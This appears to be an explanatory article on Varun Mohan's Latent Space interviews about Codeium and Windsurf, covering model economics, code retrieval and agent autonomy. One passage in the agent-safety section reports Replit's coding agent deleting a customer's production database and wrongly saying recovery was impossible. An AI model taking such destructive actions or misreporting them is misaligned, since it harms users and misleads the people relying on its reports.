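# Varun Mohan on the Latent Space podcast: the Codeium and Windsurf interviews

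## Mohan's company, its models and its enterprise customers

Varun Mohan is a software engineer who co-founded the company behind two programming tools, the coding assistant Codeium and the code editor Windsurf. In July 2025 he moved to Google, where he leads Antigravity, a product for writing software with AI. He has given two long interviews on Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who build with AI, hosted by Alessio Fanelli, an investor at Decibel Partners, and Shawn Wang, known as swyx. The first interview, *97% Cheaper, Faster, Better, Correct AI*, came out in March 2023. His colleague Anshul Ramachandran joined him for the second, *Windsurf*, which was made around the editor's launch in November 2024.

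Mohan studied computer science at MIT and then spent a few years at Nuro, a self-driving-car company, where he managed infrastructure for large deep-learning jobs. In 2021 he and Douglas Chen founded Exafunction. The company sold software for sharing GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, according to *Windsurf* (2025), an account by its investor Kleiner Perkins. A GPU usually ran one program at a time and sat mostly idle. Exafunction's software let several programs use it at once, and Fanelli cited a customer whose costs fell by 97%.

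Mohan's company changed its business in late 2022. Its engineers wrote a lot of C++ and doubted that an AI assistant could help with code as demanding as theirs. Then GitHub Copilot, the best-known assistant at the time, handled a 500-line file of C++ templates, which they struggled with themselves. They decided to build a rival. The team had eight engineers, according to AIM Research's *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating*.

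In March 2023, Codeium's only feature was code completion, in which a model suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. It ran as an extension to third-party IDEs (integrated development environments, the programs in which developers write, run and debug code) and could do only what those IDEs allowed. After running into those limits, the company built its own IDE, Windsurf. Windsurf includes an agent called Cascade. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as editing a file or running a command, getting the result and then continuing.

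In the first interview, Mohan said the company had over 10,000 users and was growing by 4 to 5% a day, which doubles the total about every two weeks. In the second, he said over 800,000 developers used the extensions. The show notes, written a couple of weeks after the recording, give over a million users for all the products. These are the company's own numbers, and the hosts were not inclined to challenge them. Swyx had published three guest posts by Ramachandran, one of which Mohan described as co-written with him. He had also used Windsurf before its release, and he called the two men friends on air.

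Swyx later went to work for Cognition, the company that bought Windsurf. He announced the move in *Cognition* on the day of a Cognition funding round, which Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025) dates to 8 September 2025, and wrote that he would keep running the podcast independently. This was most of a year after the second interview, so the job can hardly have shaped his questions, but it is relevant to what Latent Space has published about Cognition since. Latent Space's *The Oral History of Windsurf* (2025), released that July, replays both interviews. The only new conversation in it is with Jeff Wang, who had taken over Windsurf, and Cognition's Scott Wu.

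### Why Codeium ran its own models

Mohan's case for owning models began with how often completion runs. Users of some applications will wait a couple of minutes while the software reads through a lot of data. A completion tool, however, calls its model on nearly every keystroke, and a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the line. Cost per call and latency (the delay before an answer) therefore determine whether the product is viable.

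Both depend on how the model runs on the hardware. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the delay grows with the length of the answer. Serving a single user leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Processing many users' requests together uses more of it, but holding a request back until others arrive adds delay. Mohan thought the open-source serving software of the day handled this trade-off badly for such models. Exafunction had worked on the problem throughout its short existence, so that work was already done when Codeium started.

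The team first used open-source models internally. Before launch, it trained its own models on permissively licensed public code, partly because it wanted "fill in the middle", in which the model uses the code before and after the cursor to generate what belongs between.

Efficient serving let Codeium offer code completion for free, while Copilot cost $10 a month. Mohan acknowledged in the 2023 interview that the company needed something to set it apart from Copilot, which he admired, and said he planned to make money later from a paid tier and from enterprises. Fanelli commented that a company paying OpenAI for every call could not have made the same offer. That was probably right in early 2023, but API prices were already falling. The day before the episode came out, OpenAI had priced its new ChatGPT API (an interface through which a program sends text to someone else's model) at $2 per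 million tokens, 90% below its older model.

Mohan said most new founders should not copy Codeium but start on an existing API and work on getting speed and quality right together. He made an exception for products that need training on tens of gigabytes of their own data. Codeium skipped the API stage because it already knew the product could be built. He was therefore defending a decision that made sense for a team with a GPU-serving business behind it, which very few start-ups have.

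His example of model size shows what such a team can do that a customer of an API cannot. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the computation needed to train it is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 result from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tells a developer how to split a fixed training budget between the two: use about 20 tokens per parameter. Mohan applied it to CodeGen, a code model from Salesforce with 2.7 billion parameters:

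2.7 billion parameters × 20 = 54 billion tokens

Yet Mohan recalled that CodeGen had been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, though he said he might be off by a hundred billion. By the Chinchilla rule, that is a poor use of compute. If the figure was 300 billion, for example, the same amount of compute split according to the rule would have trained a model of about 6.4 billion parameters on about 127 billion tokens, and that model should have predicted code better.

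But the developer pays for training only once, while the larger model needs around 2.4 times as much memory and arithmetic for every token it generates. Chinchilla minimises error for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of serving the model. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to choose a smaller model and train it far past the Chinchilla-optimal point. Mohan said that Codeium had done this, and that a bigger model would probably have been better but slower.

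GPU memory also sets a hard limit on model size. Mohan gave the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model needs 140 gigabytes and does not fit. At one byte, it needs 70, which leaves little room for anything else.

In the same discussion, however, Mohan said that the gap in prediction accuracy between a 10-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model looks small, but that small gains of that kind are "massive wins in terms of reasoning". A small, fast model can finish a line of code but may not be able to work out how to change a dozen files, and the company had no prospect of training the largest models itself.

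### What it rented by 2024

By the 2024 interview, the company was using third-party models, mainly Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for Cascade's high-level planning. Its own models handled completion and everything else that ran on each keystroke, searched the codebase for relevant material, and turned the plan into edits. Mohan said explicitly that the strategy had changed.

Mohan kept the second group because the big laboratories had built their models around chat, where each side sends a complete message. He found those models very poor at filling a gap in the middle of a file and slightly off when making small changes at exact places. Running a model over a whole large codebase to find relevant code also required distributed systems, which his engineers were good at. Users supplied training data too. The company could see when someone accepted a suggestion and then deleted part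 of it, and Mohan said this kind of feedback had made its "supercomplete" feature, which proposes edits beyond the cursor, materially better.

Ramachandran was more critical of the old position. In December 2022 he had written a guest post for Latent Space on what it takes to build a product like Copilot. Its advice included building first-party models and not depending on other companies' APIs. When Fanelli read the list of advice back to him, Ramachandran gave the post a "B minus" overall and said they had got the first-party advice wrong. He still held to it for completion, which nobody can get out of a general model by clever prompting. But he said Cascade would have been impossible without the rapid improvement in other companies' models.

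Mohan argued that a start-up should mostly buy software rather than build it. It would be silly for his company to write its own sales software when Salesforce exists. The less obvious drawback is that a company that buys gives up the ability to build the software itself, and a small company short of time will find it very hard to regain that ability. His example was the software that runs his company's models. He doubted that they would have been on the podcast if they had adopted vLLM, a free serving library open to everyone. He added that a company must be honest about whether it can keep up with the products on the market, and should buy if it can't.

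By that test, renting the planner was correct. A start-up of that size could not match the spending of OpenAI or Anthropic, and each improvement in their models made Cascade better without the company paying for training. Mohan weighed the loss of a skill inside the company, but he did not discuss on the podcast what would happen if the planner's supplier stopped selling it.

### The case for large customers

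Completion was free, so the company needed another source of revenue. Mohan talked about enterprises in 2023, though Ramachandran recalled that a few months earlier they were probably not thinking of an enterprise product at all. By 2024, Mohan had a worked-out case for selling to enterprises.

Mohan conceded that little stopped individual developers from leaving Codeium. People paying for themselves also care whether a subscription costs $10 or $50 a month. A competitor could very quickly wipe out a company that squeezed profit out of them, so he preferred to keep the price down and concentrate on having the best product. Ramachandran said that the $10 monthly plan existed mostly to cover costs.

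Mohan expected large firms, which already spend billions on software, to care less about price and to have deeper problems. A supplier that solves those problems is harder to replace. He called this a "commercial instinct" and said it was unclear whether the instinct was right.

Much of the difficulty is that customers use many different tools, though engineers in Silicon Valley tend to assume that everyone uses Microsoft's VS Code editor and keeps code on GitHub. At some of Mohan's customers, over 70% of developers worked in IDEs from JetBrains, whose Java debugger he considered by far the best. Others used Eclipse, an older IDE for which Ramachandran said no other code assistant had an extension. Customers kept their code in GitLab, Bitbucket, Perforce and half a dozen other systems.

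Mohan's figure for GitHub's share of the Fortune 500 exists in two versions. On the recording he said that GitHub "might have" less than 10% penetration of the Fortune 500, then added "full penetration". According to the show notes, under 10% of the Fortune 500 companies *Codeium talks to* are fully on GitHub. The spoken version is a guess about all 500 firms, while the written one covers only Codeium's sales contacts, and companies that had standardised on GitHub had less reason to talk to a rival of GitHub's own assistant. In both versions, a firm could have thousands of developers on GitHub and still not count as fully on it.

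The last step is that one system can serve both markets if the company builds early for the more demanding one. Codeium packaged its software in containers, self-contained units that run the same way on any machine, so a bank could install it on its own servers. It also did the security and compliance work early, and at the time of the interview it was going through FedRAMP, the accreditation that cloud services need to sell to the US government. Ramachandran thought a company that had started with "a big SaaS blob", one online service for everybody, would have a much harder time. Codeium could also tell a firm with tens of thousands of developers that the same system already served hundreds of thousands of individuals. Ramachandran admitted that not all of this had been deliberate, and Mohan admitted that there were probably faster ways to do it.

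The two people who started this sales effort sold to 30 or 40 customers themselves before hiring a head of sales. They learned that executives ask their own developers whether they love the tool, and Ramachandran said the answer almost always affects whether the company makes the sale. So the fickleness that makes individual developers a poor source of profit also affects enterprise sales. A contract, an installation on private servers and a dozen integrations slow a switch down, but a much better competitor would still be a problem.

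### Losing Claude, and a sale in two parts

In spring 2025, reports spread that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice. According to the surviving copy of the announcement, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf withdrew those models from free users unless they used their own Anthropic account key, looked for capacity from other providers, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the editor.

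Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the main reason within days. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also pointed to a shortage of computing power. So Windsurf lost its supply mainly because OpenAI might buy it, regardless of what Windsurf was willing to pay. The interruption was short, and paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July, two days after Windsurf found a different buyer.

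The same thing has since happened to a larger competitor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would end the code editor Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November, after SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, bought Cursor. Anthropic chose to keep supplying Cursor. Suppliers' decisions are hard to predict even in similar circumstances, so an editor that can switch between several laboratories' models is better placed than one built around a single planner. Owning small completion models would not have helped with either cutoff, because the models at risk were the ones a start-up could not afford to make.

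Windsurf's deal with OpenAI fell through in July 2025, and accounts differ on why. Thurrott's *Windsurf is Acquired by Cognition* says Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, refused to authorise it, while SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) says Windsurf turned the offer down. Google then hired Mohan, Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to the technology without buying any of the company. SiliconANGLE gives the price as $2.3 billion. The better-supported figure is $2.4 billion, which Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (2025) attributes to a person familiar with the arrangement. Reuters describes all of it as licence fees, but ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* says it also covers pay for the people Google hired.

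Three days later Cognition, the maker of a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy what remained: the product, brand, intellectual property and most of the 250 employees. Neither side disclosed the price. Cognition said Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions projected over a year) and more than 350 enterprise customers, figures that Verdict also reported. Wu wrote that enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter.

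This is decent evidence for Mohan's enterprise case. The customers were worth buying even without the founders, and large firms were evidently paying. Swyx, who was joining Cognition at the time, wrote that the merged company's enterprise revenue rose by over 30% in the seven weeks after the purchase, and that fewer than 5% of enterprise customers had been using both Windsurf and Devin. The revenue figure includes Devin, so it is weak evidence that Windsurf's own customers stayed. The only publicly known price is more awkward for Mohan, because Google paid it for engineers and a licence and left the enterprise contracts behind.

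Mohan called software built around models a "massively depreciating asset" in *Google DeepMind's Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), and said that whoever bets against the model learning to do the job itself is probably wrong. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in his old company, published the piece that April. His view suits his current employer, which trains its own frontier models, but he said much the same while still running Windsurf. AIM Research quotes him from 2025 as calling every insight the company had "a depreciating insight".

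If he is right, the most vulnerable parts of the 2024 design are the company's own models that worked between the planner and the code, finding the relevant files and applying the edits. A better third-party model could take over both tasks, but it would not provide FedRAMP accreditation or an Eclipse extension.

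## Finding the relevant code in a large codebase

A language model can draw on its training and on the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. A company's private code usually isn't in the training data, so for each task a coding assistant has to find the relevant parts and put them in the window. Engineers call this search retrieval.

In the 2024 Latent Space interview, Ramachandran conceded that context windows had grown a lot, but said that an enterprise codebase has tens of millions of lines, or "hundreds of billions of tokens". That figure is too high. Kevin Hou, Codeium's head of product engineering, used a ratio of about ten tokens a line in his conference talk *Embeddings are Stunting Agents* (2024). For a codebase of 50 million lines:

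50 million lines × 10 tokens = 500 million tokens

Ramachandran was therefore off by a factor of at least a hundred, but his point holds, because 500 million tokens is 500 times what fits in a one-million-token window. Reading that much would also take too long. Hou cited a Gemini model that needed 36 seconds to process 325,000 tokens. At that rate, 500 million would take about 15 hours.

Mohan's company also tried training the model further on the customer's code, as he explained in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Windsurf with Varun Mohan* (2025). Its software trained on the customer's own GPUs between requests and paused partway through the network whenever a programmer needed a suggestion. The improvement was very modest compared with that from better retrieval. Hou also objected to the cost, since each customer would need a separate model and the customer's code would keep changing.

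### Mohan's two futures

In the 2023 Latent Space interview, Mohan described two ways in which models might get access to more information. One was for long contexts to require much less computation. Models of the time used attention, which compares every token in the window with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Going from one million tokens to 500 million means 250,000 times as many comparisons. Mohan thought a new design might make the computation grow only in proportion to length. If so, he expected people to put in as much text as they could, because a model keeps nothing from one request to the next.

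In the other future, which he thought more likely, the model itself queries a data source for what it needs. Microsoft's Bing chat, which had just come out, already worked roughly like this with web searches.

Mohan's research example was RETRO, a DeepMind language model that finds similar texts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. In his account, the system computes an embedding of the prompt, finds the nearest entries in a database, and feeds the matching documents into the model through extra attention layers. He recalled that the database held ten times as many tokens as the training data.

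The outline is right, but in the RETRO paper, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), the process repeats as the text grows. RETRO cuts its text into short chunks, looks up passages similar to each chunk, and uses them while it generates the next chunk. A second network encodes each passage separately, and the main model draws on the results through layers of "chunked cross-attention". The passages stay out of the prompt because, as *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains, attention over all of them together would again require compute that grows quadratically with length. According to *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), looking up passages by chunk makes a database of trillions of tokens workable.

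RETRO is a poor example of the second future, though, because it fetches the nearest passages automatically, and the model can't write its own query or try again with a better one. Mohan partly conceded this when he noted that DeepMind had frozen the network that computes the embeddings, so training could not improve the lookups.

Mohan still expected to need a very large embedding database, and planned to build it in-house. Vendors charged too much per gigabyte for the ten terabytes he had in mind, and he thought they had designed their products for much smaller collections. He compared this to Google's early days, when the company had to build its own systems because nobody else had its problems yet. Buying makes more sense once the interface has settled, as it did decades ago for SQL databases.

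By May 2025 the plan had changed. Mohan told The Pragmatic Engineer that his company should not write its own database. The company used Postgres, a free and very common database, on its servers, and kept some SQL and embedding stores on users' machines. The hard part was running the GPUs, because each query required trillions of operations.

### What an embedding can leave out

Those operations came from a different kind of retrieval, which Mohan had defended in the 2024 interview. He said embeddings worked for many searches but could not capture everything a complex question might depend on. His example was a request to find all the quadratic-time algorithms in a codebase.

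An algorithm takes quadratic time if its running time grows with the square of the size of its input. For example, a function might look for duplicate customers by comparing every customer with every other. An indexing tool turns that function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before anyone asks about running time. The embedding will probably reflect that the function deals with customers and duplicates, but it won't necessarily reflect how the running time grows. A quadratic-time sorting routine in the graphics code has almost nothing else in common with the function, so a search for similar embeddings is unlikely to return both.

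Mohan stated the general objection more clearly in 2025, saying that an embedding compresses a piece of code without taking the question into account, so it would have to be useful for every possible question. The problem also comes up in more ordinary work. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests searches in which the necessary file may be a test, or the source of a bug in another module, with text that is not close in meaning to the request.

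Hou also noted that the embedding models he compared scored within about five points of each other, which he took as a sign that the method had reached a ceiling. This is weak evidence, because models with similar designs and training data could score similarly for other reasons.

### Reading the code with the question in hand

Codeium's alternative was a system called M-Query. It makes thousands of model calls in parallel, each checking whether one item from the codebase is relevant to the question. The system then ranks the items, taking into account the programmer's open files, nearby directories and recent changes. Ramachandran compared the idea to running a calculation over raw data instead of over a "materialized view", the database term for a stored result computed in advance.

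This is far more expensive than embedding search. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read one token. For a hypothetical model with one billion parameters and the codebase above:

2 × 1 billion parameters × 500 million tokens = 10¹⁸ operations

Without embeddings, a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 40 minutes to answer one question. Embeddings let the company read the code once and update the stored numbers when the code changes. Each question then requires one short embedding and a fast comparison with those numbers.

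Reading 5,000 snippets of 500 tokens each, however, would take the same GPU only about 12 seconds, and many GPUs could share the work. That fits Hou's description of an answer that starts within seconds, but it requires an earlier stage that narrows down a very large codebase. Mohan described such a stage in 2025. His company combined keyword search, links between pieces of code, and embeddings, and then had models read large chunks of the results. He called embeddings a tool in the toolkit and said they helped the system find more of the relevant code. At the time, the company's own models processed over 500 billion tokens of code a day. That is enough to read a 50-million-line codebase in full only about a thousand times, and well over a million developers had tried the product.

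There is little evidence on accuracy. Hou said that users in a trial gave more thumbs-up and accepted more generated code, but he gave no numbers. He also said that Codeium's computation cost a hundredth of what competitors paid, but he didn't describe the comparison. Reading items one at a time can also miss problems that span files. If a loop in one file calls a function in another file that contains a second loop, the code's quadratic running time isn't apparent from either file alone.

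In the 2024 interview, swyx loosely likened Codeium's method, as he put it, to "late interaction", which the Stanford researcher Omar Khattab had promoted through his ColBERT system. Mohan had never heard of it but thought it sounded very similar. However, the two methods differ on the point Mohan cared about.

Ordinary embedding search usually stores one list of numbers for each snippet, while late interaction stores one for each token. When a question comes in, the system embeds its tokens too, finds the most similar token in the snippet for each one, and adds up these similarities to get the snippet's score. This keeps much more detail than a single list, but the system still computes the numbers for the code in advance. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model of 17 million parameters for this step. In M-Query, by contrast, a model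 reads the code and the question together.

### Agents that search with text tools

Many coding agents have since taken a simpler approach. The agent runs grep, a program that finds every line containing a given string or pattern, reads some of the files, and searches again. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that some prepare the codebase in advance, while others leave the model to find the relevant code itself.

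Simple search tools have done well. *ContextBench* (2026) found that an agent using basic shell commands often retrieved better context than four more elaborate systems, one of which used embeddings. In code completion, a function name that the programmer has already typed is the right search term for finding the function's definition. *Better Call Grep* (2026) found that exact matching located the definitions of functions and variables better than embeddings did, and took under 0.02 seconds on average.

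The drawback is that an agent may need 10 to 20 rounds of searching, each with a delay. Cognition, Windsurf's new owner, found that its agents often spent over 60% of their first turn looking for context. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Cognition trained to find context faster. Swyx, by then at Cognition, is a co-author.

SWE-grep runs up to eight searches or file reads at once. It has three rounds to explore and a fourth to return a list of files and line numbers, which the main agent then reads. Cognition trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking the right files and lines. The reward penalised irrelevant results more than missing ones, because irrelevant code did more harm to the main agent, which could usually find missing code with a few more searches.

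On Cognition's internal test, the SWE-grep models matched or beat leading general models at finding code and took about a tenth of the time. When Cascade used them on a set of difficult programming tasks, it completed the same number of tasks as before, but faster. According to Devin's *Fast Context* documentation, these models still do Cascade's code search in Cognition's desktop product.

### Measurements in favour of embeddings

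Cursor, a rival editor, trained its own embedding model on records of agents at work. In November 2025, it reported 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about a codebase when using grep with embeddings instead of grep alone. The effect in daily use was much smaller, with users keeping 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in large codebases, according to ZenML's *Enhancing AI coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025). AI Engineer (2026) points out that many requests benefit little from such a search, so the average can hide larger gains on those that need it.

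GitHub added a similar tool to its Copilot agent in March 2026. It cut the time per task by 2% and left quality unchanged, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026). Even Cursor may now rely less on embeddings. In the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a user with a fully indexed codebase of 250 files saw only grep and file reads in the agent's logs. The reply was that the setup was fine and there was nothing to enable.

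*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for embeddings. The study tested four models on 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Agents with embedding search answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents that sent a second agent to explore with text tools. Each correct answer also cost less than half as much with embedding search.

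Excluding one model, Gemini 3 Flash, cuts this gap from 19 points to about 9. Also, 41.8% of the text-search failures happened when the two agents handed work to each other, so those failures are weak evidence about grep itself. The advantage shrank as projects got larger, and the largest had only 861,000 lines, so the result may not carry over to a codebase with tens of millions of lines. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, SWE-Explore, in which exploring agents beat conventional retrieval at finding the lines to change.

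Lasbordes and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training small agents to find the files behind a bug report, either with grep or with a late-interaction tool that one of them had created. On a set of Python bugs, a model with 1.7 billion parameters found 57% of the right files using the late-interaction tool and 26% using grep before training. After training, it found 73% and 71%. A model can evidently learn to guess good search terms, which makes up for most of what grep lacks. The trained late-interaction agents were still slightly more accurate overall at choosing files and were considerably faster, but the grep agents were better at identifying the exact function.

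Combining methods, as Mohan described in 2025, also has some support. *CodeGrep and the File Discovery Tax* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of an index that combined code structure, embeddings and keywords. The index raised accuracy at locating the right code by 39.6 percentage points, while raising the share of tasks solved by only 7.9 points. Agents without the index presumably found much of the code anyway, but they spent $2.92 per solved task instead of $2.30.

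### Which future arrived

The second future Mohan described has largely come about. Models now choose what to search for and search again if the first results are poor. But they use ordinary tools, and the giant embedding database he expected to need has turned out to be optional.

Context has also become cheaper, but not cheap enough to make retrieval unnecessary. Context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens in early 2023 to a million, so an agent can read dozens of files in one session. Even with a larger window, models would still become less accurate as irrelevant text builds up.

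Mohan's own example, finding all the quadratic-time code in a codebase, remains difficult. These benchmarks mostly test whether a system can find the few places relevant to a bug or a question, but he asked for every case. Quadratic-time code contains no particular string that grep could match, and SWE-grep's three rounds of eight searches cannot cover 50 million lines. Finding every case would still require a model to read all the code, at roughly the cost worked out above.

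## From completing a line to carrying out a task

In the 2023 Latent Space interview, Mohan judged products built on language models by their latency, quality and correctability, his word for how easily a user can fix a wrong answer or keep its good parts. Code completion met all three criteria. Suggestions appeared almost at once and were good enough for the job, and a programmer who disliked one could keep typing or delete half of it.

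He compared this with a tool that turns a written comment into a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before merging. Suppose the tool changes ten files. The edits to files two and four are consistent with each other, but the other eight are inconsistent. The programmer doesn't know that in advance, so they have to read all ten, work out which edits belong together and rewrite the rest. This can easily take longer than making the change by hand.

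Some made-up numbers show how much the size of a change matters. If users throw away every wrong answer, a tool saves time only when:

chance of being right > time to review ÷ time to write by hand

To save time, a suggested line that takes one second to read and ten to type has to be right more than 10% of the time. A ten-file change that takes half an hour to review and an hour to write has to be right more than half the time, and it's harder to get right. If a model handles each file correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 95% per file, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, but a modest improvement in the model can still be enough to make the tool worth using.

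Mohan concluded that generated pull requests made good demos but weren't ready to ship. He was sure they would work eventually, but thought they would probably need an entirely new model, trained on commits and other records of how code changes. He advised founders to stick to generating pieces of code small enough to be reliably useful until then, because users lose trust quickly.

Even a completion can be too long. Mohan cited a study of GitHub Copilot without naming it, and his description matches *Grounded Copilot* (2022), in which Barke, James and Polikarpova observed 20 programmers. In the paper's "acceleration" mode, a programmer knows what comes next and wants to write it faster. In "exploration" mode, the programmer doesn't yet know how to solve the problem, so they write a comment and hope for a long suggestion that may use unfamiliar functions.

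Codeium guessed the mode partly from the cursor's position. A programmer inside an if-block, the code that runs when a condition is true, is probably in acceleration mode. Mohan's rule was not to generate the else-branch, which covers the opposite case, until the programmer had finished the if-block. A wrong else-branch would make them think about a case they hadn't got to yet.

### Why Windsurf had to be an editor

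By the 2024 Latent Space interview, the company was selling the kind of tool Mohan had considered premature. The planning models it rented had improved a lot, and its retrieval system could find the files a change would affect. The special model he had expected turned out not to be needed for planning.

Mohan admitted that the company had also been wrong to assume that passive tools such as completion would have to get good first, while tools that respond to requests would lag behind. Most of his engineers had got little out of ChatGPT, because they had to give it a lot of context and could search the codebase very quickly themselves. His co-founder practically never used it. Then the company built Cascade, and Mohan said that everyone there now used it, including engineers from the self-driving industry who were hard to impress.

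Cascade also drew on the developer's trajectory, the sequence of actions they had taken in the editor. Ramachandran's example was a developer who opens part of a directory, makes some edits and tries some commands in the terminal. The agent can often work out from these actions what the developer wants. For instance, if someone has renamed a database field, opened a file that still uses the old name and run a failing test, a short request to finish the job is probably enough.

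An extension to Microsoft's VS Code had access to only some of this. Mohan said the company could not previously tell whether a developer had opened the file explorer, but in Windsurf it could. VS Code also gave the company no way to display the changes suggested by its "supercomplete" feature, which had been working for some time, so the engineers showed them as PNG images. In Windsurf, the engineers built the display in a couple of hours.

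Part of the problem was that Cascade produces a lot of code, which Mohan wanted developers to be able to review and correct easily. He said nobody would use the product if the review screen was too ugly to use, no matter how good the underlying research was. VS Code was the most restrictive editor, and he found JetBrains' editors much more configurable.

Mohan contrasted Cascade with agents that receive a complete written task and do it on their own. He thought such agents suited new apps. With existing software, developers start from a general idea and find out what they want as they write, dropping some approaches along the way. They can't write a full specification at the start because they haven't yet made all the decisions it would need.

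The argument is good, but a trajectory has gaps too, such as an in-person conversation about why the field needed a new name. It also depends on the developer doing some of the work, because an agent that takes over more of the job has fewer human actions to learn from. That makes trajectories an awkward basis for the autonomy Mohan wanted next.

### Approving every command

Fanelli asked whether Cascade was a Trojan horse for complete automation in the style of Devin. Mohan said the product should become fully agentic and that limited human interaction was "100% the goal", but that many hard problems remained and he couldn't give a deadline. He also wanted the agent to be faster, and eventually to suggest the rest of a pull request before the developer asked.

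At the time, users had to approve every command that Cascade ran. Mohan found this fairly annoying but understood why it was necessary, because an agent free to run anything might erase his hard disk. A Hacker News commenter had once called Codeium's first product a virus, and Mohan joked that the commenter would be right if that happened.

His simplest remedy was to run the agent on another machine, so that a bad command could not touch the user's files. He saw some trade-offs but accepted that everything might eventually run remotely. Wherever the agent ran, he also wanted saved snapshots of the whole system, so that it could revert after a mistake or make several attempts from the same starting point and keep the best one. The agent also had to return to the human at the right times.

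The company had already studied parallel attempts internally. Mohan said the attempts could mostly share one machine, because each wrote perhaps a few thousand bytes and needed little computation. Delay and side effects were both obstacles. For example, if one attempt changes the structure of a test database while another is running its tests, the second may fail for reasons unrelated to its code.

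These remedies protect a machine much better than they protect anything connected to it. Suppose an agent fixing an invoicing bug deletes records from a company's live database and emails the customers. Restoring the agent's machine brings back its files, but it doesn't restore the records or unsend the emails. Running the agent on a remote machine wouldn't protect the database either if that machine had the password, and running five attempts in parallel could email the customers five times.

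A deleted database can be recovered only if it was backed up separately. In 2025, the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's entire production database and wrongly told the customer that recovery was impossible, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The customer recovered the data with a rollback. Some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone, so an agent must either have no access to them or get a human's approval each time.

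Ramachandran suggested deciding what to automate by looking at how often people have to correct the agent. If they correct it constantly, it isn't ready to work alone, and its output will pile up unread like the warnings of a linter (a program that flags suspect code). But usage data might show that some kinds of task never need human involvement, and the company could automate those.

This is a sensible way to find routine work, but it measures only how often a task fails, not how much damage a failure does. A task with a 0.3% failure rate still has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. That risk may be acceptable for renaming variables, but a single failure when deleting temporary files could wipe someone's disk.

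A lack of corrections can also mean that nobody checked the work. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure is self-reported, but it suggests that an approval button protects users less than it seems to.

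The company went ahead before all of these problems were solved. When the episode came out, Latent Space's show notes listed automated terminal commands among Windsurf's first wave of new features.

Safety comes up in the interviews mainly in terms of keeping users' trust and not damaging their machines. Neither interview discusses alignment (whether an AI system's goals match what people want), catastrophic risk or the regulation of AI. Mohan came closest to these subjects in 2023, when he said you wouldn't trust GPT-3 with someone's life while explaining why self-driving companies needed their own models.

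### Antigravity

Google launched Antigravity on 18 November 2025, four months after hiring Mohan. Antigravity had an editor with completion and inline commands, and a separate "manager" screen for running several agents at once. Google argued in its launch post that agents should have their own space, not just a chat box in a sidebar.

The manager has since become the main product. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes a desktop app with no code editor, where Google now puts most of its effort. The user describes a task, and the agent reads the project, makes a plan, edits files, runs tests and tries the result in a browser. If a check fails, the agent tries again. The user approves some steps and reviews the changes at the end. Google still offers a command-line version and an editor based on VS Code.

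This is close to the approach Mohan had thought best for new apps. Because the app has no editor, it can infer less from the developer's actions, so the written request has to explain more. Copes demonstrates the app by building a running-pace calculator from an empty folder. *Antigravity & WebMCP* (Shah, 2026) describes an agent Mohan showed in May 2026 that had built a working operating system from scratch in 12 hours. Both examples are new projects, which fits Mohan's earlier distinction between building new apps and changing a large codebase that other people wrote.

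Parallel work is the most developed of Mohan's remedies. Users can run several conversations at once, each in its own project, and the agent works until it finishes or needs the user. But the project and the commands stay on the user's computer, and only the prompts and relevant code go to a remote server. The danger Mohan described in 2024 therefore remains, and it first became apparent nine days after the launch.

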